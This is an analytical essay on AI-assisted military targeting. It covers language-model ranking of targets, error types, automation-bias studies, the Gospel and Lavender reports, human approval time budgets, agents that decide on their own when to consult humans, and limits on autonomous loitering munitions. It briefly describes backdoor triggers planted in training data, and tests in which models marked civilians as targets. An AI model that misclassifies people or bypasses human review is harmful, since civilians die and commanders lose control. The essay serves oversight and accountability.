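Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, entered this process after image recognition. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported on their use to rank targets. Defense One (2026) described Central Command's use of Anthropic's Claude to connect targets with wider war aims. According to CSIS, a former chief technology officer of Maven told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

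Unlike a detector, a ranking model works on targets that have already been nominated. It might receive 60 of them, along with the commander's priorities and the positions of friendly aircraft, and return an ordered list with reasons. This task doesn't include checking whether the first target on the list is really a launcher, so if a decoy is entered as "launcher, confirmed", the model can give persuasive reasons for striking it first.

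The order of the target list still matters a great deal, because staff cut the list where they expect to run out of weapons. A model can also distort the order by misreading technical terms. In Army doctrine, to "destroy" a target means to leave it unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission, and Modern War Institute warns that a general-purpose model would not use this definition by itself. A model that treated "destroy" as "hit hard" might recommend the wrong weapon, or count a launcher as destroyed when its crew could repair it by evening.

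Staff can easily test a ranking by shuffling the list of targets and asking again, since their order should make no difference. They can also delete one fact, such as the launcher's range, and see whether the reasons change. These tests can show that a ranking is unstable, but not that it is right, so an officer still has to compare the top entries with the commander's guidance. Staff should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. This is a practical concern because the Pentagon has fallen out with Anthropic, and CSIS found it unclear which company's model Maven would use next.

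### Common errors and their signs

Outdated information is probably the easiest error to spot. A launcher that a satellite photographed at dawn may have left by noon, while its symbol stays on the map. Staff should suspect this error when the newest observation is older than the vehicle's usual dwell time. They should check the date of the observation itself, because software can give a file a new date without any new evidence. A building's file can also go out of date, for example if soldiers have left and a school has moved in.

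Decoys are harder to identify. A dummy launcher may have the right shape but none of the activity that usually surrounds a real one, such as a crew at work or supply vehicles coming and going. An enemy can also attack the software directly. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites research on physical objects that mislead detectors in aerial images, and on hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training data. A person might spot such a trick at once, but only by looking at the original image and not just the software's label.

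Unfamiliar conditions cause a different pattern of errors. A model that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes may fail in a desert, and one that learned from sharp images may fail on blurred ones, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Staff may notice the number of alarms jump or collapse when the weather changes, although the enemy has done nothing. Probasco recounts that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps saw an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. They could do so because the developers took part in the exercises. A headquarters at war may have to switch the model off and go back to human analysts until somebody can retrain it.

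The last error is counting one observation twice, which makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose one aircraft intercepts a signal from the launcher. The raw data goes to the headquarters, and an ally who received the same data sends its own report the next day. The file now appears to have two sources. Matching observation times suggest a shared source, as do two positions that are wrong by the same amount. Language models can make the duplication harder to notice, because two summaries of one intercept may have almost no wording in common. Each report should therefore identify the original sensor, and the software should count sensors rather than reports when it assesses how well a target is supported.

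### Published tests of accuracy

Public figures for Maven's accuracy are old, and developers have had more than two years to improve the models since. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures also omit the false-alarm rate, so nobody can work out from them how many of the yellow boxes were right. C4ISRNET reported another figure that year, a "target pass" in under a minute, but it measures only speed.

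In the newest test, published in November as *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI asked language models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models often marked civilians as targets. The company tested 14 models from eight developers, partly on synthetic images, and did not assess accuracy in real targeting, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The result is therefore little evidence about Maven's specialised detectors, but it is a good reason not to use a general-purpose model as the second check on an image.

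In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) raises an objection similar to Ekelhof's, that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from targeting software. That software needs to be tested on sets of objects that include decoys. The results should state how many of the objects were real targets, and report missed targets and false alarms separately for each kind of terrain and weather. The Pentagon could withhold the results for particular enemy weapons and still publish the method and the overall error rates. Its public statements about Maven have mostly covered how many people use it and how fast it works.

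## Whether the person approving a strike exercises judgement

An officer can satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike without exercising judgement. The log shows the same approval whether the officer read the file on a launcher, doubted it and checked it, or just clicked a button. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* answers fears about autonomous targeting by pointing out that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander decides. That is a fair description of the procedure, but people can carry out each of those steps with very little thought.

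### What a real approval needs

An officer's approval of a strike is a decision only if the officer could have refused for a good reason. The officer therefore needs time to look at the evidence, some of which must come from a source other than the software that proposed the target. The officer must also know when the software tends to fail, and have the power to refuse without being penalised.

Campaigners and engineers have proposed similar requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to ensure that approvers have enough time and information to exercise genuine judgement. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the phrase "human in the loop" too thin and treat human authority as a property of the system's design. In their scheme, staff can reject an output without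 breaking the workflow, and can see which model, data and rules produced it. Hard cases go to a more senior person automatically, and no output can trigger force by itself. The paper is mostly about keeping governments independent of AI suppliers and reports no experiments, but an inspector could check for each feature.

| Condition | What an inspector can check | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes between opening a file and deciding, by hour and type of target | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows |
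| Independent information | Whether the officer opened the original image or a report from another sensor | Most approvals rest on the software's summary alone |
| Understanding of the system | Whether officers can predict, on test cases, where the software will go wrong | They cannot name any conditions in which it does badly |
| Power to refuse | What happens to a target after a refusal | It goes to another officer with no new evidence |
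| No penalty | Later postings and appraisals of officers who refuse often | They soon leave the approval desk |

An officer's refusal rate means little unless we also know how many of the targets reaching the officer are wrong. Suppose tests show that 10 in every 100 are wrong. If the officer refuses two in 100, at least eight wrong targets get through. But if the staff have already removed nearly every mistake, refusing two in 100 may be too many.

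The inspector can avoid this problem by planting target files known to be wrong, such as one that labels a fuel truck as a launcher, and counting how many the officer catches. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In a headquarters, the system would have to prevent any planted file the officer approves from becoming an order.

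An officer who catches all 20 planted files could still have a true miss rate of almost 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. (The upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) after *n* files without a miss.) It takes about 60 files without a miss to bring the limit under 5 per cent, so inspectors would probably pool results across a unit. They also shouldn't plant files too often, because an officer who meets one every few minutes will be more alert than on an ordinary night. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

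None of this works without records. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found similar ignorance in Congress during the fighting with Iran. After the strike on a school in Minab, lawmakers asked whether a human reviews the AI's output "and at what point", in a letter that Common Dreams quoted. Wei and Shu would log the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that fired, every human intervention and the outcome. For the first two rows of the table, the log would also need to show which evidence the officer opened and for how long.

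### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or act on a prompt that other evidence contradicts.

In the experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

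*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing a suggestion that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a one-hour introduction to Maven could leave an officer trusting Maven more without being better at spotting its errors. However, the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it didn't test the effect of a course.

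The experiments closest to a strike decision are in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook and colleagues (2024). The 558 participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, judged one of the pictures from memory and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, and their accuracy fell substantially. They could not look at the picture again, so the result is a warning about approvals where the officer has only a memory and a recommendation.

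No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the most useful figure, how often serving targeting officers accept a wrong recommendation. Military trials have mostly measured other things. The Royal Australian Air Force summarises an American exercise in which AI recommended targets to speed up decisions and human judgement complemented the machine's. In another US Air Force experiment in 2025, according to Major General Robert Claude, software produced about ten courses of action in ten seconds, while people needed some 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's options were workable, so someone had to notice the ones that weren't.

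### From volunteers to trained crews

In some studies, professionals do better than online volunteers, though not by enough to dismiss the problem. Some difference is to be expected, since the volunteers have no training and nobody dies if they guess wrong.

*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a simulator study of airline pilots. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it was healthy. About two-thirds of the pilots later remembered supporting evidence that had not been there. An officer's honest memory of checking a target could be wrong in the same way, which matters if an investigator relies on it.

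Medicine offers a cleaner comparison of novices and experts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced graded about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect of bad advice, but even the most experienced radiologists graded more than half of those scans wrongly.

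The percentages from civilian tests don't carry over to a targeting cell, but officers there probably also defer too readily to the system's recommendations. Drills and a habit of asking for confirmation should reduce this tendency. It should increase when officers are tired, when a general is waiting, or when a launcher they wrongly reject could shoot down a friendly aircraft an hour later. In 2003, Patriot air-defence crews trusted wrong classifications even though they knew their equipment well.

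### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed claims about approvals in war concern Israel's campaign in Gaza. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported on a system called the Gospel in November 2023 and on another called Lavender in April 2024. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

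The officers said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after a sample check found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, largely making sure that the target was a man.

If 37,000 people were marked and 90 per cent of them had such membership, about 3,700 did not. What the check covered was a worse problem than the 20 seconds it took, which have attracted most of the attention. Confirming that the target is male removes women whom the software marked by mistake. It cannot, however long it takes, catch a man marked by mistake because he shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone.

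The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's rules.

The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but both may be accurate about the reviews, because the military described a rule and the officers described what they usually did. The military's reply gave no review times or refusal rates, which would have been the best rebuttal. The officers were few and anonymous, but their account is specific and comes from direct experience. It is reasonable to believe that some officers spent 20 seconds on some targets in the first weeks of the war, but unsafe to treat that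 as the average for the whole campaign.

The military has been more open about the Gospel. In November 2023 it said the aim was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification a person makes. A complete match could mean that the machine is excellent or that people have stopped disagreeing with it.

The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*, drawing on the Jerusalem Post, reports that more than 11,000 targets were struck between 7 October and 2 November 2023. That is about 400 a day, or one every three and a half minutes. It also reports that the target bank, a stock of targets that AI helped to build, raised the number of targets staff could identify in ten days from ten to a hundred. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), citing the +972 report, raises the concern that AI works as a "permission structure" for killing, because an officer can treat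 the machine's nomination as sufficient grounds.

Lavender is an imperfect guide to attacks on air defences, because an officer with a good image and a minute to spare can do more to verify a launcher than to verify a person's membership of an organisation. The officer can recognise a launcher by sight, though it may be a decoy, but can't see membership in a photograph.

### The time budget

If a headquarters has *k* teams approving *N* strikes in a period *T*, they can spend an average of *kT*/*N* on each strike. For 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, that is about 1.4 minutes per strike with one team and about 14 minutes with ten teams working in parallel.

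| Arrangement for 1,000 strikes in 24 hours | Minutes available per strike |
|---|---|
| One approver who never stops | 1.4 |
| Ten teams in parallel | 14.4 |
| Ten teams that spend half their time on other duties | 7.2 |
| Ten teams, during a peak of 400 strikes in two hours | 3 |
| Ten teams, with 800 targets checked earlier and reconfirmed in 2 minutes each | 64 for each of the 200 new targets |
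| The same, but reconfirming takes 10 minutes | 32 for each of the 200 new targets |

Keeping ten teams on duty around the clock requires at least twenty teams, each with someone who has engagement authority. If commanders cannot find that many people whose judgement they trust, they have to strike more slowly or accept shorter reviews.

Most of the thinking about a prepared target happens before the approver sees it. Analysts may have spent months on a fixed radar site, and lawyers may have reviewed it twice. The approver then needs to know whether anything has changed since. The figure of 1.4 minutes per strike, which comes from dividing 24 hours by the number of strikes, therefore understates the human effort behind a planned opening attack. People who cite it as proof of carelessness leave out this earlier work.

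A short late check saves time without weakening the review only if it uses new information. An officer who spends two minutes on an image taken that morning may see that a school has opened next to the radar, but rereading last year's file for two minutes can't reveal it. The log will show the same review time in both cases, so an inspector should look at observation dates as well as review times.

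Nobody has done the work in advance for targets that appear during the fighting, and AI is raising their number fastest. The US Army told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment and could reach 5,000 with more advanced tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. With one officer approving targets around the clock, 55 a day allows about 26 minutes for each. To allow the same time at 5,000 a day, the Army would need about 90 officers approving targets at any moment.

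### When software interprets the evidence first

More time helps only if the officer can use the material on the screen to find what is wrong with a target. Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents make this impossible. She means agents that use a large language model to plan steps towards a goal, query databases or sensors, evaluate the results and repeat the process until they classify the goal as met.

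Older software for combining sensor data follows rules that designers set beforehand, such as asking a person whenever confidence falls below a threshold. An agent can decide when to ask. In one of Davidovic's examples, the agent has a record that the shade of trees altered a vehicle's colour last time, so it accepts a lower confidence level or sends another sensor without consulting anyone. Even if designers write rules for when the agent must ask, a language model interprets those rules.

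Agents also interpret orders. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would split the order into smaller goals and rearrange them whenever a new radar track appeared. It also draws on its memory of earlier missions, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the officer. The officer then can't tell whether the difference reflects relevant information from those missions or a mistake.

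She argues that human judgement must at least be part of the explanation for why a force struck one target rather than another. In her view, the selection and combination of data largely determine that choice. If an agent does this work, the explanation lies mostly in what the agent kept and discarded, and the officer's approval adds little. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out an alibi supported by video. Anyone asking why the person was charged would look at the missing video before the prosecutor's signature.

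She considers three objections. The first is that people exercised judgement earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. She accepts some distance between judgement and outcome, but thinks agents that rewrite their own sub-goals create too much. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She doubts they could keep up without a second AI, and supervising that AI means judging its performance rather than judging a target. The third is that a human still makes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

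Davidovic's comparison is good, but it shows less than she wants. Commanders have always worked from evidence that somebody else selected. She can answer that a person made the selection, so human judgement formed part of the explanation and an investigator could question that person. That is true, but the loss is then in the analysts' work, and a headquarters could repair it by keeping analysts who work from the raw data. Similarly, a prosecutor who demands the whole police file will also find the alibi. The officer's judgement becomes empty when nobody has the time or access to check the evidence behind the summary, so her conclusion holds for a force approving thousands of targets a day but is much weaker for one approving ten.

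She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents. Her main example is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but she notes that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at its core. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign against Iran. That puts a language model in the process, but a model that ranks a list when an officer asks is not yet choosing its own sensors.

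Davidovic considers a ban on agents in this role unrealistic because they are already in use in some forms, and she leaves open whether they should be banned in an ideal world. She would rather stop treating human sign-off as the main safeguard where it is "window dressing", test people and agents together, and build some controls that no language model interprets. The last idea is the most practical. A fixed rule outside the model could block any target supported by only one sensor. The agent could also be required to list the evidence it discarded, and staff could rerun a sample of cases with its memory wiped to see whether it produces the same targets.

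### The hearing of 16 September 2026

That autumn, witnesses raised similar worries at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but doesn't write legislation. According to Oliverio, they told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named decision-support systems alongside autonomous weapons and listed the erosion of meaningful human control among its concerns.

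The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software. Those organisations hold the review times and refusal rates that could be used to test the objection, so the hearing put it on the public record without that data.

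Two of the witnesses' organisations had published on the subject earlier in the year. Feldstein (2026) wrote in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that the scale of AI-enabled conflict in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a moratorium until states ensure, among other things, that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and that the speed and scale of operations stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". A moratorium is unlikely while several armies are racing to field these tools, but the second condition is still useful because a headquarters can measure it. In an exercise, staff could mix false targets into the files, raise the number of files per hour until officers start to miss the false ones, and set the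 limit for real operations below that rate.

### Designing the review

One remedy is to hide the software's confidence score until the officer has looked at the evidence and recorded a first opinion. This also addresses Dorsey's concern that turning complex assessments into numerical thresholds steers commanders towards the machine's choice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind on 199 people. Making people think before they saw or accepted the AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice, though participants liked the most effective designs least.

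Having officers record a judgement before they see the software's answer can also make them more likely to reject correct answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays. Those who committed to a reading before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed. In targeting, wrongly rejecting a launcher in a town is usually a less serious error than wrongly approving a strike there, unless the launcher is about to fire. Officers can also infer from a file's arrival in the approval queue that the software has identified a target. Mixing in files on ordinary vehicles would weaken that cue.

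Requiring written reasons is easier by comparison. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. An officer might write one sentence on what would make the strike unlawful and which evidence rules that out. The officer has to write it personally, because a language model could generate one for every target in the queue. With 1.4 minutes per strike, writing the sentence would take up most of the review, so the requirement suits targets near civilians better than a radar in the desert.

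Separating the people who find targets from those who approve them is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a second check. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) found that the bias was as persistent in professional aircrews as in pilots working alone. Training about the bias and on-screen reminders to verify had no effect. The approver should therefore start from different evidence, such as the original image without the analyst's label.

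Some checks can also happen earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that offers extra data about a target's surroundings, which users confirm or reject before it enters the checks for civilian harm. This gives the officer a narrower question that is easier to answer, such as whether a building is a clinic. But it also adds another approval that users could give without thinking, so inspectors should plant errors in this data too and see whether users catch them.

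A bill in the House would make independent evidence compulsory. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in July 2026, would for five years require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Of all these remedies, it deals most directly with what went wrong in the Lavender account. Its drafters would have to define "non-AI source" carefully, since an analyst looking at the same blurred picture might count as one. The bill's other main requirement is weaker, because it accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal force, which a hurried click would satisfy.

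The Pentagon could adopt most of these measures by order, without Congress, though it could undo an order just as easily. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Lushenko as saying that the military and the public both believe humans ought to oversee these tools. If that is right, officers may not resist a cap on files per hour or a planted fuel truck in the queue, as long as their commanders don't judge them by how many strikes they approve.

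## Setting limits on weapons that search for their own targets

An officer who approves a strike on a particular launcher can look at a picture of it first. If the officer instead sends a weapon to search for launchers, there is no picture, because nobody has found the target yet. The officer has to decide in advance what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and what it should do if it loses contact with its operators.

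### Why air defences are the usual case

Suppressing air defences is the usual example of a job for weapons that search for their own targets. Deveraux, whose monograph the US Army War College published in January 2026, calls it their most straightforward mission and writes that most countries are already developing theirs for it. Part of the reason is that a radar has to transmit to find aircraft, and the frequency and timing of its pulses usually reveal its type. A sensor can pick up these pulses from far away, at night and through cloud.

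Mobile air-defence radars are also hard to attack because their crews often switch them on briefly and then drive off, so a radar's last known position may be useless by the time an aircraft arrives. Many radars are deep in enemy territory, where jammers disrupt radio links and missiles threaten crewed aircraft. A weapon that can circle for an hour or more can wait for a radar to come back on. If the crew keep the radar off for fear of attack, it can't guide missiles, so the weapon has suppressed the battery without hitting anything.

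A radar's signal identifies the type of radar but doesn't show whether there is a clinic next door. It doesn't always identify the owner either, since Ukraine and Russia both operate air-defence systems of the Soviet S-300 family. Missile launchers are even harder to identify because in many batteries they rely on a radar on another vehicle, so a weapon searching for the launcher has to recognise a truck by its shape.

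### What earlier weapons left to the machine

The main difference between a missile that homes in on a radar and a weapon that searches for one is how long it flies. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the American HARM missile with Israel's Harpy, a drone with a built-in warhead. Both attack surface-to-air missile sites. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and covers about 55 miles (90 kilometres), while Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. The launching officer's information about the area may therefore be hours out of date when Harpy strikes.

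IAI's brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) describes Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Palladyne AI's marketing page of the same title recommends it for strikes on A2/AD defences and advertises that forces can launch it without knowing where the target is. This capability is useful to a buyer, but when forces use it, nobody has checked the particular radar Harpy will hit.

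American forces have used munitions with a little of this freedom. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Deveraux, the Army fired artillery shells that each released two submunitions, which scanned an area about 150 metres across and attacked a vehicle inside it. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, describes a bomb from the same war in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The bomb released 40 small munitions over an area of up to 15 acres, and each munition selected its own armoured vehicle. Work explains that the Pentagon counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the group of vehicles.

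The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, was far less constrained. Sailors fired it towards a ship beyond the horizon, along a bearing and to an estimated range. If it found no ship there, it used its radar to search everywhere the ship could have sailed since the launch. A ship doing 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of some 2,400 square kilometres, which might also contain ferries and tankers.

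The Navy never used this missile in combat and has since retired it. Paul Scharre, whose book *Army of None* Deveraux quotes, calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. Scharre thinks commanders hesitate to fire expensive weapons like it unless they clearly know where the target is, in which case they hardly need one that can search.

The closest predecessor of a weapon that hunts missile launchers is LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. American engineers developed it after the 1991 war with Iraq to find ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and drove off. It was a miniature jet-powered missile with a laser sensor for recognising shapes. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) and destroy any target that matched its library of approved types. That area is more than 2,600 times as large as 15 acres.

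The test results were encouraging. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that an early version without an engine picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tank targets. But it started only 1.8 kilometres away, and a row of tanks is an easier background than a valley with lorries in it. According to AeroSpace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005), Lockheed Martin flew a version with a data link and an operator in the loop in October 2005, and said it had redirected the weapon in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this version flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searching for targets and reporting them.

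The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. Work writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if commanders enlarged the search area or extended the mission. A data link could have solved this problem, but it would have raised the price and created new vulnerabilities.

Deveraux thinks AI and cheap, mass-produced drones have since reversed the balance of cost and benefit. Low prices remove one reason not to fire, but they don't make a search of 160 square kilometres any safer, and they make a force more likely to launch fifty weapons at once.

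### Limits set before launch

Most proposals for controlling these weapons rely on the limits discussed in Geneva, which cover target type, area, duration and number of attacks. The table applies these limits and two others to a weapon that searches for missile launchers.

| Limit | Example for the launcher | What the commander gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attack only vehicles that match one model of launcher | Other valuable targets, and launchers whose crews have changed their outline with nets or branches |
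| Area | Search one valley of 100 square kilometres | A launcher that has driven over the ridge |
| Duration | Stop searching after 40 minutes | A launcher that stays hidden until the weapon has gone |
| Number of attacks | No more than four in the valley | The rest of the battery |
| Civilian presence | Search only after surveillance has found the valley empty | The time this takes, and launchers parked near houses |
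| Lost link | End the mission after five minutes without contact | Any attack that the enemy can jam |

The older the last sighting, the more a limit on the search area reduces the weapon's chance of finding its target. A launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a drone saw it half an hour ago, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. A search box of 100 square kilometres covers 8 per cent of that. If the sighting is ten minutes old, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres and the same box covers most of it. Roads and hills narrow the possibilities further, but a commander needs better reconnaissance to set a tight limit without giving up most of the chance of success.

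Limits on target type are difficult to write. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Many missile launchers are wheeled, so this rule might prevent attacks on the targets a commander most wants to hit. He also considers allowing attacks only on easily distinguishable targets such as air defences and tracked vehicles. He thinks this could address the most pressing international concerns but would make the weapons less useful, so he prefers to forbid particular actions and leave the rest to commanders.

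In one of Deveraux's examples, weapons watching an enemy supply route might attack any group of three or more vehicles, or any bulk fuel system. Software can count vehicles reliably, but three relief lorries would also match. Such criteria need to be chosen with care, because one that a sensor can easily apply may have little to do with whether the target is military.

A weapon often cannot detect whether civilians are nearby, so people have to use it where and when none are present. The best example is the Cold War CAPTOR mine, a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. It ignored surface ships and released its torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of hitting the wrong target extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The location removed much of the need to distinguish between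 targets, which a weapon on land would have to do with its sensors.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, which Deveraux quotes, American diplomats proposed something similar on land, such as confining an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex that is itself a military objective. This would keep the weapon away from passing lorries, but planners would still have to check for a medical post or prisoners inside the complex.

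### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux argues that Directive 3000.09 explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on using one. He notes that the word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. He groups his proposed rules for use into four "pillars".

To be certified, operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions. One organisation would be responsible for doctrine and training, for example the Army's centre for artillery or its centre for aviation. Deveraux would name this organisation now and move the responsibility later if a more suitable one appears. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command might be a candidate, but Vincent reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to finalise the plans for it.

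On authority, Deveraux proposes that policy state who may release each weapon. Joint task forces or divisions would control the most controversial ones, which operate deep in enemy territory. Brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. He models this on the existing rules for the Army's long-range tactical missiles and for mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. He warns that reserving every release for the defense secretary or a combatant commander would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that forces rarely use.

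To restrict the use of autonomous weapons, he wants staffs to complete a checklist before each mission. It would cover flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. Staffs would also use it to narrow the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and record why the unit needs an autonomous weapon, for instance because the unit has no air support or is about to be overrun.

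Accountability means reporting unintended engagements, investigating them with technical experts on the team, and sharing the lessons. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation safety.

His air-defence scenario shows how the pillars would work together. A headquarters is planning a coordinated attack on radars, long-range rocket launchers and command posts, but has too few aircraft and drones to watch every place these targets might be. It watches some areas itself and assigns others to autonomous weapons. Certified planners confine the weapons to suspected enemy areas and to the times when friendly aircraft will be vulnerable. Weapons that find nothing destroy themselves or return to base. Standing orders authorise the attacks, much as they do in existing "kill boxes", the marked areas in which forces may attack with less coordination.

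The scenario is reasonable for radars and less so for command posts. Deveraux suggests programming weapons to look for "tentage with heavy electromagnetic-spectrum emissions", but a field hospital also has tents and radios. He acknowledges that many strikes would go unobserved. This is a serious problem for the accountability pillar because a unit cannot investigate a mistaken attack it does not know about. Each weapon could send back a final picture before impact, but if jamming blocked it, the headquarters would have to send another sensor to look at what the weapon hit.

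### How errors add up over a search

The larger the area a weapon searches, the more likely it is to mistake another object for its target, as a simple model with invented figures shows. Suppose that a region contains 0.05 objects per square kilometre that the weapon could confuse with a launcher, such as certain lorries, and that it mistakes each of them for a launcher 2 per cent of the time. In 100 square kilometres it meets five such objects. The chance that it classifies all five correctly is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, so the chance of at least one misidentification is about 10 per cent. In 400 square kilometres it meets 20 such objects, and the chance of at least one misidentification rises to about 33 per cent.

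If *D* is the density of confusable objects, *A* the area searched and *e* the error rate per object, the chance of at least one misidentification is 1 − (1 − *e*)^(*DA*).

| Search | Confusable objects met | Chance of at least one misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² of desert with a tenth of the density | 0.5 | About 1% |
| 100 km² | 5 | About 10% |
| 160 km², the size of the LOCAAS box | 8 | About 15% |
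| 400 km² | 20 | About 33% |
| 100 km² for two hours, with ten more lorries arriving each hour | 25 | About 40% |
| 100 km² near a town, with ten times the density | 50 | About 64% |
| Fifty weapons searching 100 km² each | 250 | Over 99% |

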